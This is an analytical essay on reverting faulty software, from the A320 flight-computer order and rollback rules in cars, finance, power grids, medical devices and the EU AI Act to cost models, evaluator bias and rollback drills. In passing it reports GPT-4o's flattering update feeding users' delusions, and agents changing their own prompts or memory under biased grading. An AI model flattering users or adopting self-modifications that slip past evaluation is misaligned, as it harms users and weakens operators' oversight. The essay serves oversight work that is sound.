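Airbus sent airlines its instructions on 28 November, 29 days after the flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made them compulsory the same day. Airlines had to change the software before each affected aircraft's next flight, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop.

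The orders left airlines no choice of version. According to Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), none of the earlier versions for this type of computer had the fault, but the original directive, EASA's *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025), accepted only one of them, L103+. A version without this fault could still be unsafe to restore. According to a rule published by the US Department of Transportation, the FAA had already made airlines replace version L80 with L81, and later decided that they needed even newer versions. Those older orders set a minimum version, and the new one banned a single version above it.

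Mechanics verified that an aircraft had reverted by reading the part numbers of its computers. They first checked both ELACs for the part number that identified L104. If the ELACs could take software over a data connection, the mechanic loaded L103+ into one and checked its part number again before moving on to the other. Otherwise, the airline had to replace both computers with units that already contained L103+. The airline then had a week to report the result to Airbus. By 1 December, Airbus (2025) counted fewer than 100 aircraft still to modify, out of about 6,000 that might have been affected.

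The work itself was cheap. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours of labour for each of about 550 affected US aircraft, or $140,250 in total. This excludes parts and cancelled flights. Airlines probably lost something useful too, because Airbus's list of modifications describes L104 as supporting "safety beyond standard". The flight manuals also had to change, and EASA was still clarifying how in July 2026.

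Nobody outside the investigation knows exactly what was wrong with L104. Airbus blamed intense solar radiation, but SIDC found no solar proton event under way that day and thinks a cosmic ray is more likely. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels didn't cross-check, but admits this is a guess. He also writes that the reversion resolved the problem, but flight records alone aren't enough to establish that yet. With one known incident across thousands of aircraft, a few months without another would have been likely with L104 too. Confidence in L103+ has to come from laboratory work that Airbus hasn't published in detail. The order was still sensible, given the possible consequence and the three-hour repair.

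In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order. It keeps the ban on L104 but also allows later versions that Airbus approves, so airlines can upgrade again.

### Cars, banks, power grids and medical devices

Other regulators include rollback in general rules, but they differ on when an operator needs it. UN Regulation 156, which the EU applies to new vehicles, covers cars that receive software updates. Its main requirement is that a vehicle can "restore systems to their previous version" after a failed update, according to a presentation by Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis. The regulation lets the manufacturer put the vehicle into a safe state instead, which the copy on Glama defines as an operating mode "without an unreasonable level of risk".

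The duty covers only updates that fail or stop partway. If an update installs correctly but makes the car brake badly, this paragraph doesn't require the manufacturer to be able to restore the previous version, though recall law may still require a repair. Most of the AI failures in earlier sections also came from updates that installed correctly and then behaved badly, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did.

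For finance, the European Union (2024) adopted technical standards under DORA, its Digital Operational Resilience Act. Article 17 requires banks and other firms to have procedures for "aborting changes or recovering from changes not successfully implemented", with named responsibilities. The word "successfully" is open to argument, since a bank could say that it had successfully implemented a bad credit model. The article also requires firms to assess how a software change affects existing security measures. This applies to rollbacks too, because the standards cover all changes to software, and Knight Capital's disastrous uninstallation shows why it matters.

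The same standards give clearing houses at most two hours to recover their critical functions. OpenAI took about a day to replace GPT-4o, so a clearing house that relied on a model that slow to replace would need another fallback, such as staff or simpler software that could take over within two hours.

NERC's *Reliability Standard CIP-010-3*, an earlier edition of the North American standard for computers on the electricity grid, states its purpose as "to prevent and detect unauthorized changes". A utility records a baseline for each system, which includes custom software, open network ports and security patches, according to a guide by MRO, a regional grid organisation. Staff must authorise and document any change from that baseline. Texas RE explains that, on the most critical systems, the utility must look for changes at least every 35 days and investigate any that nobody authorised.

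With a baseline, an operator knows exactly what to restore, although a separate standard, not CIP-010, covers the plans for restoring it. CIP-010's 35-day interval between checks would be much too long for a chatbot. The faulty Grok update of July 2025 was active for 16 hours, so one check at a random moment in each 35-day period would have had about a 2% chance of catching it (16 hours out of 840).

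The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device get approval for changes in advance. Under its guidance, a predetermined change control plan should include a "Description of Modifications", a "Modification Protocol" and an "Impact Assessment". In a hypothetical example, the maker of a tool that finds fractures on X-rays might plan to retrain it for new scanners. In the plan, the maker would state how it will test each new version and what share of fractures the version must find. The maker could then release a new version without a new application, as long as that version met the plan's requirements.

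A plan could also list a rollback among its modifications. If it doesn't, the maker can follow the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, under which a change generally doesn't need a new clearance if it only returns a device to the specification of its most recently cleared version. If the maker has released five small updates since that clearance, restoring the fourth isn't a return to the cleared specification, and the maker has to assess it like any other change. When the maker reverts a device to reduce a risk to health, it normally also has to report the correction to the FDA within ten working days.

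| Rule | Trigger | Authority | Evidence | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A320 order | An unsafe condition in a certified version | EASA and FAA give the order; airlines carry it out | Part numbers read from both computers | Report to Airbus within a week |
| UN Regulation 156 | An update that fails or stops partway | The manufacturer, under an update process that the authorities have certified | Proof that the vehicle can restore the old version or reach a safe state | Purpose, systems affected and test results for every update |
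| DORA standards | A change that the firm must abort or recover from | Approvers independent of the staff who request and make changes | Controlled testing and quality assurance | Purpose, scope, timetable and expected result; later assessment of emergency changes |
| CIP-010 | A departure from the baseline | Staff whom the utility authorises | Comparison with the baseline | The baseline, each authorisation and each investigation |
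| FDA change plans | A modification listed in the plan | FDA approves the plan; the maker applies it | Test thresholds fixed in advance | The plan, test results and version history |

Of these, only the A320 order names the version to restore. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires manufacturers to document whether each update affects a system the authorities have approved, and to keep the approval file for at least ten years after they stop making the vehicle. The regulation doesn't name a version to restore, but an engineer could use this file to choose a good one.

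### Stopping and correcting a system under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as lifts. So no operator has to follow the high-risk provisions described here yet.

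Article 14 requires a provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to design the system so that a person can halt it in a safe state using "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The Act doesn't define that state. For a CV-screening tool, it might mean that applications go into a queue for human recruiters. It would not be safe for the tool to halt by rejecting everyone whose application it hadn't yet read.

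Article 15 allows providers to make a system robust through redundancy, which may include "backup or fail-safe plans". They can meet the robustness requirement in other ways, so the Act doesn't require every high-risk system to have a fallback of the kind described in the previous section.

Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. A rollback could be one way to bring it into conformity. The provider must also tell distributors and the organisations that use the system, called deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Under Article 26, deployers must suspend their use of the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed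 presents such a risk.

Article 73 deals with the conflict between stopping harm and keeping evidence. After a serious incident, a provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The restriction covers investigations and doesn't mention emergency corrections, so it probably doesn't forbid an immediate rollback. But deleting the faulty version after reverting would create a legal risk as well as an engineering one. It would be safer to save a copy before the rollback and tell the authorities as soon as it happens.

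### Could a rollback be a substantial modification?

A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must put it through a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. A change counts as substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The definition doesn't exempt changes that restore an earlier version.

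Suppose a provider is running version 8 of its CV-screening tool and wants to go back:

| What the provider restores | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| All of version 7, under a rollback procedure described in the original assessment | No, because the provider planned the change |
| All of version 7, with no such procedure, though version 7 met every requirement | Probably not, if it still complies under today's conditions |
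| The version 7 model with version 8's database and tools | Possibly, because nobody has assessed the combination |
| Version 6, which couldn't show recruiters the reasons for a score | Probably, because it weakens human oversight |
| Version 5, assessed only for warehouse jobs, while customers now use the tool to hire nurses | Probably, unless the provider also withdraws it from nursing |

A provider could argue that returning to an assessed version is never a substantial modification, since a second assessment would only repeat the first. This argument is persuasive for an exact return, but weaker for the mixed version in the third row or where circumstances have changed. If version 7 was accurate for applicants in 2027, it may be less accurate for those in 2029. The definition is also awkward because a change can "affect" compliance by improving it. Read literally, it could cover an unplanned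 rollback that corrects a breach, which would penalise providers for acting quickly. Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and courts will presumably consider the definition's purpose when they interpret it.

A provider can disable its system immediately, but if the old version needs a new assessment, the provider can't lawfully offer that version until the assessment is complete. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself, which might take days if its files are in order. Some biometric systems may need an assessment by an outside body, which would take longer. The provider can avoid most of this delay by describing the rollback procedure in the original assessment, including which versions it may restore and which tests each must pass first.

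A deployer that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider under Article 25 and takes on the provider's duties. For example, an employer that restored an old prompt in a recruitment tool without consulting the vendor could become responsible for the whole system if the old prompt made the tool less accurate.

### Restricting or withdrawing a general-purpose model

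Chatbots like GPT-4o and Grok mostly fall outside the high-risk rules, but the Act's separate rules on general-purpose AI cover the models behind them. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, a developer of one of the most capable models has to judge whether the model's systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with a biological attack, are acceptable. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if they are. Otherwise it has to keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary,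 and add safeguards before continuing.

The developer sets its own criteria for what is acceptable but must justify them to the Commission's AI Office. The code doesn't specify which older model, if any, should replace one that a developer withdraws.

The code is more exact about reporting. A developer whose model is involved in an incident has two days to send a first report if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or fundamental rights. Flattery that fed one person's delusions might fall into the last group, but only if someone connected the harm to the model.

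### Who should be able to revert

The aviation and finance rules both let people act first and complete the procedure later. The FAA normally has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before imposing it. It skipped this step for the A320 because it had "good cause", sent the order directly to known owners and operators, and made it binding on receipt. It published the rule 38 days later and took comments until 19 February 2026. The European Union requires financial firms to have procedures to "document, re-evaluate, assess, and approve emergency changes after their implementation".

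An operator of an AI system could give its on-call engineer a similar power, limited to restoring any version on an approved list or putting the system into its fail-safe state. The engineer should be able to do either without asking anyone. The September incident at OpenAI, when staff weren't sure whether a run should have stopped, is a good reason to put this in writing. But the engineer shouldn't be able to use the emergency route to install new text. A rollback tool that accepted any text would let one person change the system's rules without review, as an xAI employee did with Grok's prompt.

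A second reviewer is useful for any version that isn't on the list, because the old version may have a weakness that a later one fixed. But review delays the rollback. In the earlier example of a change that causes 500 extra failures a minute, a five-minute review adds 2,500 failures. Suppose one emergency rollback in 20 picks the wrong version, a wrong choice prolongs the incident by two hours, and the reviewer catches four mistakes out of five. The review then prevents an average of 2,400 failures (0.05 × 0.8 × 60,000), about as many as the delay adds. If the wrong version could also leak customers' data, the review is clearly worthwhile. Approving the list before an incident gives most of the protection without the delay.

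The same limits shouldn't apply to ending the emergency. Restricting a system in a hurry usually does limited damage, while lifting the restriction too soon can bring the original harm back. One person could be enough to start a fail-safe state, but ending it could require two people, at least one of them from outside the team that wants the system running. Some tools, such as the sepsis monitor described earlier, are exceptions because turning them off is dangerous.

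Users need to know that a rollback has happened because the system they have learned to use has changed again. Regulation 156 is a good model. It requires car manufacturers to be able to tell users the purpose of an update, what it changes, how long it takes and which functions won't work meanwhile. A notice about an AI rollback could add the dates of the faulty period, so that people can recheck the output they received then. If the rollback leaves a known security hole open, the operator has a reason to delay releasing the details, but not to hide the rollback from regulators.

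Someone who didn't take part in the rollback should review it soon afterwards and have the power to reverse it. Emergency measures tend to become permanent if nobody has to renew them. EASA took more than seven months to replace its emergency order with a settled one. That may be reasonable for an aircraft, but an AI company would release several models in that time.

### When a developer withdraws its own rule

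Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own rules for developing models that could cause catastrophes. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if it didn't have the safeguards it had specified for a given level of danger. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

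Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests of dangerous capabilities were harder to interpret than it had expected, and that governments had been slow to act. Under version 3.0, Anthropic replaces the old promise by publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its goals for safeguards, and regular Risk Reports on its models.

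Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that he understood the change, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. A more basic objection is that the new version releases Anthropic from its promise to pause when competitors are close behind. That is when the promise is most needed, because a company is then most tempted to carry on. In Anthropic's defence, a promise that it expected to break under pressure wouldn't have protected anyone, and it was at least open about withdrawing this one.

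If a fail-safe state rests only on a company's promise, the company can remove it by revising the promise. An airline can't remove the ban on L104 by publishing a new policy. Anthropic has a partial substitute for a binding outside rule because it signed the EU code, which also forbids going ahead when risks are unacceptable. But Anthropic sets the criteria and can revise them too, as long as it explains the revision to the AI Office.

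### How far the aviation comparison holds

EASA could write a short, enforceable order because of conditions that aviation had built up over decades. AI services meet some of them:

| Condition | A320 flight computers | AI service on the operator's own machines | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interfaces | Yes: known sensors and control surfaces | Partly: fixed formats, but open-ended language and changing tools | No: each user chooses the tools |
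| Certified earlier versions | Yes | Rarely: mostly the developer's own tests | No |
| Known fleet | Yes, down to each aircraft | Yes, apart from software that customers have built on it | No |
| Outside authority that can order a reversion and check it | Yes | Partly, in the EU | In law perhaps, but hardly in practice |

The operator of a hosted AI service can track what its machines are running more easily than an airline can track its aircraft. It can compare a hash of the live prompt on thousands of machines within minutes, without inspecting them in person, and could give a regulator the results the same day. The A320 figures had to pass from mechanics to airlines to Airbus, and some aircraft had to wait for replacement computers.

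Interfaces are a harder problem. L103+ returned to an aircraft with the same sensors, wiring and controls it had been certified to work with, but a restored older chatbot has to work with new tools, saved memories and users who have formed new habits.

The biggest gap is the lack of certified AI versions to revert to. EASA could name L103+ because a regulator had already approved it against fixed requirements, so on 28 November nobody had to decide what a safe flight computer was. When OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o, it had no sycophancy test to check that version against. A regulator with full power to order the rollback could have made OpenAI withdraw the faulty update, but would have had to rely on OpenAI to say which model should replace it.

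## Choosing between reverting, repairing forward and a fail-safe state

Because no regulator names a safe version, the operator has to choose one itself, usually before it knows what caused the fault. In *Generic mitigations*, Mace (2020) advises engineers to shorten the "time to mitigate" rather than the time to fix. A mitigation is any action that reduces a fault's impact, and it's far easier to prepare a few that work for many faults than to diagnose each fault faster. Reverting and entering a fail-safe state are both mitigations of this kind. An operator can choose between them by estimating how much harm each would allow before a lasting repair is ready.

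### A simple comparison of costs

The estimate needs five numbers, and the letters have different meanings here from those in the earlier formulas:

- *h* is the hourly harm under the faulty rule.
- *t* is the number of hours an option takes to act.
- *p* is the chance that it works.
- *r* is the hourly harm in the state it produces.
- *T* is the number of hours until the lasting fix.

**cost = h × t + [p × r + (1 − p) × h] × (T − t)**

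The first part is the harm done before the option takes effect. The second is the average harm from then until the fix, allowing for the chance that the option fails and the harm continues at *h*.

In this example, *h* is 10 in arbitrary units and the repair takes 72 hours:

| What the operator does until the repair is ready | t | p | r | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the faulty rule running | – | – | – | 720 |
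| Reverts | 24 | 0.9 | 2 | 374 |
| Enters a fail-safe state | 1 | 0.99 | 4 | 298 |
| Enters the fail-safe state, then reverts at hour 24 | 1, then 24 | 0.99, then 0.9 | 4, then 2 | 238 |

The combined plan does best because the fail-safe state limits losses during the day the rollback takes. Losses under this plan are 10 in the first hour, about 93 over the next 23 hours and about 134 over the last 48.

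That figure assumes that if the rollback fails, users suffer the full harm for two days. If the operator instead notices the failure at once and returns to the fail-safe state, the average falls to about 209. If the operator can't return, leaving the fail-safe state at hour 24 is worthwhile only if the rollback has more than about a 74% chance of working. The simulated robot arm described earlier, whose rollbacks worked 79.6% of the time, would only just exceed that threshold.

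The ranking changes if the fail-safe state is itself harmful. Where patients depend on a service, switching it off might do 12 units of harm an hour. The combined plan would then do about 420 units of harm, so reverting alone would be better, at 374. Staying in the fail-safe state for all 72 hours would do about 861, more than doing nothing. In this model, a fail-safe state helps only if it does less harm per hour than the faulty rule, however reliably the operator can enter it.

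The choice also depends on how quickly the operator can revert. If reverting only requires restoring a prompt and takes two hours, it costs about 216. Entering the fail-safe state first would reduce that by about 6, which probably isn't worth interrupting everyone's work.

A quick repair can make a rollback unnecessary. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how engineers responded to software incidents, counted seven in which they deployed a fix and five in which they rolled back. The numbers are small, but they suggest that engineers often find it as easy to release a corrected setting as an old one.

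### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a failed attempt leaves the situation unchanged, but Knight Capital's rollback made it worse. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes a similar case from 2016, when Google's engineers tried to end a 15-minute YouTube outage with a risky method of shedding load and set off a cascading failure. The paper concludes that engineers can accept more risk when trying to end a more severe outage.

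The average, *h*, also doesn't show whether harm can be undone. A fault with a 1% chance each hour of leaking every customer's records, a harm of 1,000, has the same *h* of 10 as a steady stream of bad answers. But a rollback can't undo a leak, and the chance that one has already happened rises from 1% after one hour to 21% after 24. An operator facing a fault like this should put the system into a fail-safe state before calculating whether to revert or repair.

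The fail-safe state and the rollback can also fail together. If their failures are independent, this happens in one incident in 1,000. If both rely on the same broken system, it could happen in one in 100. The average cost of the combined plan would still be 238, but the full cost of 720 would be ten times as likely.

Google's *Emergency Response* describes a near miss of this kind. A configuration change crashed machines across the company, including those that ran many of the tools for diagnosing crashes. The engineer who released the change reversed it within five minutes, partly because they happened to be reading the chat channels where colleagues were complaining. Google also had command-line tools that worked without the crashed systems, though its engineers needed more practice with them.

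The operator will probably be least sure of *h*. If *h* is equally likely to be 1 or 19, its average is still 10, but the right decision depends on which it is:

| | Cost if h is 1 | Cost if h is 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the faulty rule running | 72 | 1,368 |
| Enter the fail-safe state, then revert | 184 | 292 |

Acting needlessly wastes 112 units, while waiting when the fault is the serious one wastes 1,076. The operator should therefore act if it thinks the chance of the serious fault is above about 9%.

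*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which examined incidents at Microsoft, provides some evidence about real values. Of the alarms raised by automatic monitors, 11.0% were false for generative AI services, against 3.8% for other services. Most alarms were therefore real, though many must have been for minor faults. People rather than monitors detected 38.3% of the generative AI incidents. Engineers took an average of 1.12 time units to mitigate generative AI incidents, against 0.65 for incidents in other services. The study doesn't define the time unit, so an operator can't use these figures for *t*.

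Engineers ended 15.2% of the AI incidents with a rollback and 7.6% with a code change, which they found slower. These percentages don't give *p*, because they leave out the rollbacks that failed. Another 19.7% of incidents ended on their own, and a rollback tried just before one of them ended would have looked like a success.

### A rule for accepting updates

To estimate *h* and *r*, an operator has to compare versions, and often a language model does the grading. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a rule for deciding whether an agent may permanently change its own prompts, memory, tools or workflow. It works like this:

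1. The operator freezes the proposed version, so that nobody can tune it to the test.
2. The operator runs it and the current version on the same fresh tasks. The new version must be better by a set margin, δ, on at least one main objective.
3. On every ability the operator wants to protect, the new version may be at most ε worse than a fixed reference version.
4. The new version must pass mandatory checks, such as limits on its permissions, which no score can offset.
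5. The operator releases it on a limited scale, and restores the current version if it fails there.

Comparing each update with a fixed reference prevents gradual decline. If each update were instead compared with the one before and could be two points worse, the agent could lose 20 points over ten updates without failing a test. Lonkar lets the operator replace the reference only after a separate test, and adds up the losses that these replacements permit.

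The rule also corrects for an evaluator that is too generous to the new version. On a separate sample of tasks, the operator grades both versions with its usual evaluator and with a more trustworthy method, such as a panel of people or an automatic check of the result. The difference shows how far the usual evaluator exaggerates the new version's advantage. The operator then calculates a cautious estimate of the true advantage:

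**L = d − √(2 ln(1/e) ÷ n) − b − √(8 ln(1/e) ÷ m)**

Here *d* is the average advantage that the usual evaluator finds on *n* tasks, and *b* is the average amount by which it exaggerates on the *m* tasks of the separate sample. The square roots are safety margins against chance, and *e* is the small risk of error that the operator accepts in each estimate. The update passes if *L* is at least δ on one main objective and at least −ε on every protected ability. Lonkar makes *e* smaller for each successive update, without restarting the count after a rollback, so that the chance of ever accepting an unsuitable update stays below a fixed limit, such as 5%.

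Lonkar tested the rule in a simulation of 3,000 campaigns, each with ten updates. Each update was equally likely to be good, with a true effect of +0.25, or harmful, with an effect of −0.10. An update needed an effect of at least 0.05 to pass. With an evaluator bias of 0.25, Lonkar's rule accepted no harmful updates, while a naive rule that skipped the correction accepted at least one in 2,997 of the campaigns.

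The result follows almost directly from the settings. A bias of 0.25 makes a harmful update look like an improvement of 0.15, well above the pass mark. The other three campaigns probably contained no harmful updates, since ten good ones in a row should occur about three times in 3,000. With a bias of 0.10, harmful updates looked neutral, and the naive rule rejected them all. The simulation shows how the correction works but can't show how often real evaluators are biased enough to need it.

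Correcting for bias makes it harder for good updates to pass. With 5,000 tasks in each sample, Lonkar's rule accepted between 52.6% and 76.2% of good updates, depending on the bias, while the naive rule accepted all of them. With 20,000 tasks, both rules accepted all of them. The variation at 5,000 tasks is odd because Lonkar's rule subtracts the bias, so it should accept about the same share at every level of bias. Each figure is based on about 15,000 good updates, so the variation is unlikely to be due to chance, and Lonkar doesn't explain it.

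Larger samples take a lot of work. Lonkar calculates that, to be confident of passing an update that beats the threshold by 0.10, an operator needs 84,564 comparisons for each measure, rising to 231,929 by the hundredth update. For the first update, 67,651 of these need the more trustworthy method. At a minute each, they would take over 1,100 hours of human work, which no one could do during an incident. An operator could do some of it beforehand to decide which versions belong on the approved list for rollbacks.

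The correction also has to be based on tasks with the same bias as the main tasks. In another test, Lonkar gave the evaluator a bias of 0.25 on the main tasks but only 0.05 on the tasks used to measure that bias. The rule then accepted harmful updates in all 3,000 campaigns, even with samples of 100,000, because the large samples only made the wrong estimate more precise.

Lonkar says that none of this involved a real agent. The simulated tasks were independent, whereas an agent's tasks may share a user or a memory. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter acceptance rule, though not Lonkar's, on agents that learned to trade in a partly simulated market. The stricter rule cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised the rate of missed improvements from 0 to 16.5%. Under either rule, the agents' validation tests agreed with later, unseen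 tests only about 56% of the time. The stricter rule helped mainly by accepting fewer updates, as it was no better at recognising good ones.

### A biased evaluator and the decision to revert

An evaluator's bias can lead an operator to adopt a harmful update, and the same bias can then discourage the operator from reverting it. If the evaluator scores the harmful version 0.15 higher than the old one, the operator will think that a rollback would make the system worse. If the operator reverts anyway, the system's scores will fall even as its users become better off. An evaluator biased towards the old version would instead prompt needless rollbacks.

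Keeping the same evaluator doesn't solve this, because its mistakes can depend on which version it is grading. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three language models judge 20 pairs of successive coding agents and compared their verdicts with the results of running the code. The judges' release decisions differed from those based on the results in 11 of 60 cases. Ordinary errors could have caused at least that many disagreements, but the judges also approved faulty code more often when it came from a more capable agent, which is a clearer sign of bias. New versions are usually more capable, so judges like these would tend to miss the faults that call for a rollback.

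In one of Li's customer-service tests, GPT-4o's success rate was nine points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but GPT-6 Sol, acting as judge, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better. Claude often used a tool and replied to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbade but the official scoring ignored. If that policy matters to the operator, the judge's preference had some merit. The operator should decide before an incident whether such rules matter.

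Judges are least useful when versions perform similarly. *GAUGE* (2026) reports that one judge, Opus 4.8, preferred the worse agent in 45% of pairs whose success rates were within five points of each other, which is hardly better than chance. Every judge was nearly perfect when the gap was wide.

Changing the model that judges outputs adds another source of error. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same research proposals to old and new versions of three judges. Upgrading one judge replaced 59% of the proposals it had ranked in the top 30%. An operator should therefore use the same version of the judge for both sides of a comparison, and regrade the old outputs after upgrading the judge.

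Checking a sample by hand is safer than relying on a judge. In Li's coding tests, running both versions on 80 tasks and checking the real results gave a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way. That is enough to confirm a ten-point drop within hours, but not a three-point drop. Reusing a correction measured on the previous version raised the average error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Comparing versions directly instead of grading each alone may also help. *DoppelVet* (2026) did this before agents saved changes to themselves, and reduced declines in safety from 30.39% of runs to 0.43%.

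An operator should also require less proof for a rollback than for an update. Lonkar's rule keeps the current version when the evidence is inconclusive, which is sensible when that version is sound. But if the operator already suspects the current version, the rule would keep a harmful version in use whenever the tests were too small to be conclusive. In that case, the operator should return to the last verified version when the evidence is inconclusive, provided that version is safe to restore.

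### A procedure to rehearse

An on-call engineer could follow these steps without knowing the cause:

1. If the fault could do harm that nobody can undo, enter the fail-safe state immediately, unless that state carries a similar risk.
2. Otherwise, estimate the hourly harm of the faulty rule and of the fail-safe state. Enter the fail-safe state if it does less harm, unless a rollback would take only an hour or two.
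3. Save the faulty version and its logs, if this won't prolong serious harm.
4. Choose the newest approved version that predates the fault, meets the version floor and can read the current data. If there isn't one, use the fail-safe state until the repair is ready.
5. Restore that version for a small group and check the results by hand. If it fails, return the group to the fail-safe state. If it works, extend it to everyone.
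6. Repair forward, and release the repair in stages.

The operator should set a time limit for the first two steps. If nobody has decided by then, most services should default to the fail-safe state, but those that are more dangerous when switched off should keep running under the faulty rule.

Rehearsal matters because a rollback can fail for reasons nobody has noticed. Google once deliberately blocked access to one of its databases to see what depended on it. Important systems failed, and engineers' attempt to roll back the change failed too, because nobody had tested the procedure. They restored access within an hour by another method, and Google now requires thorough testing of rollback procedures before large exercises of this kind. The company has run a programme of deliberate failures since 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Such drills are worth repeating because later changes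 can break a recovery process that used to work, as GitLab's *Disaster Recovery Practice (DR Gamedays)* notes.

A rollback drill for an AI system should test at least the following:

- **Stored data.** The new version should save memories and leave tasks unfinished before the team reverts. Lonkar recommends keeping a recovery package with the old configuration, the matching tool versions and routing settings, and any steps needed to convert memory.
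- **Access.** The team should work without the systems that might be down. In 2017, when a fault logged out 350 million Google users, staff had been planning to coordinate their response on Google's own chat and video services, as Walcer and colleagues recall.
- **Scale.** Restoring ten machines doesn't show that the operator can restore thousands. After a bug wiped many of Google's smaller server sites, its reinstallation system couldn't handle so many machines at once, and most of the capacity took up to three days to return.
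- **Failure.** In some drills, the organiser should secretly supply an old version that doesn't work, to see whether the team notices and returns to the fail-safe state.
- **Time.** The team should record how long it takes to decide, to switch the last machine and to confirm that the old rule is in force.

The drills also give better estimates of *t* and *p* for the cost formula. It takes 11 successful rollbacks in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate is above 76%, just over the 74% needed in the example. That confidence holds only if the drills were about as hard as a real incident.
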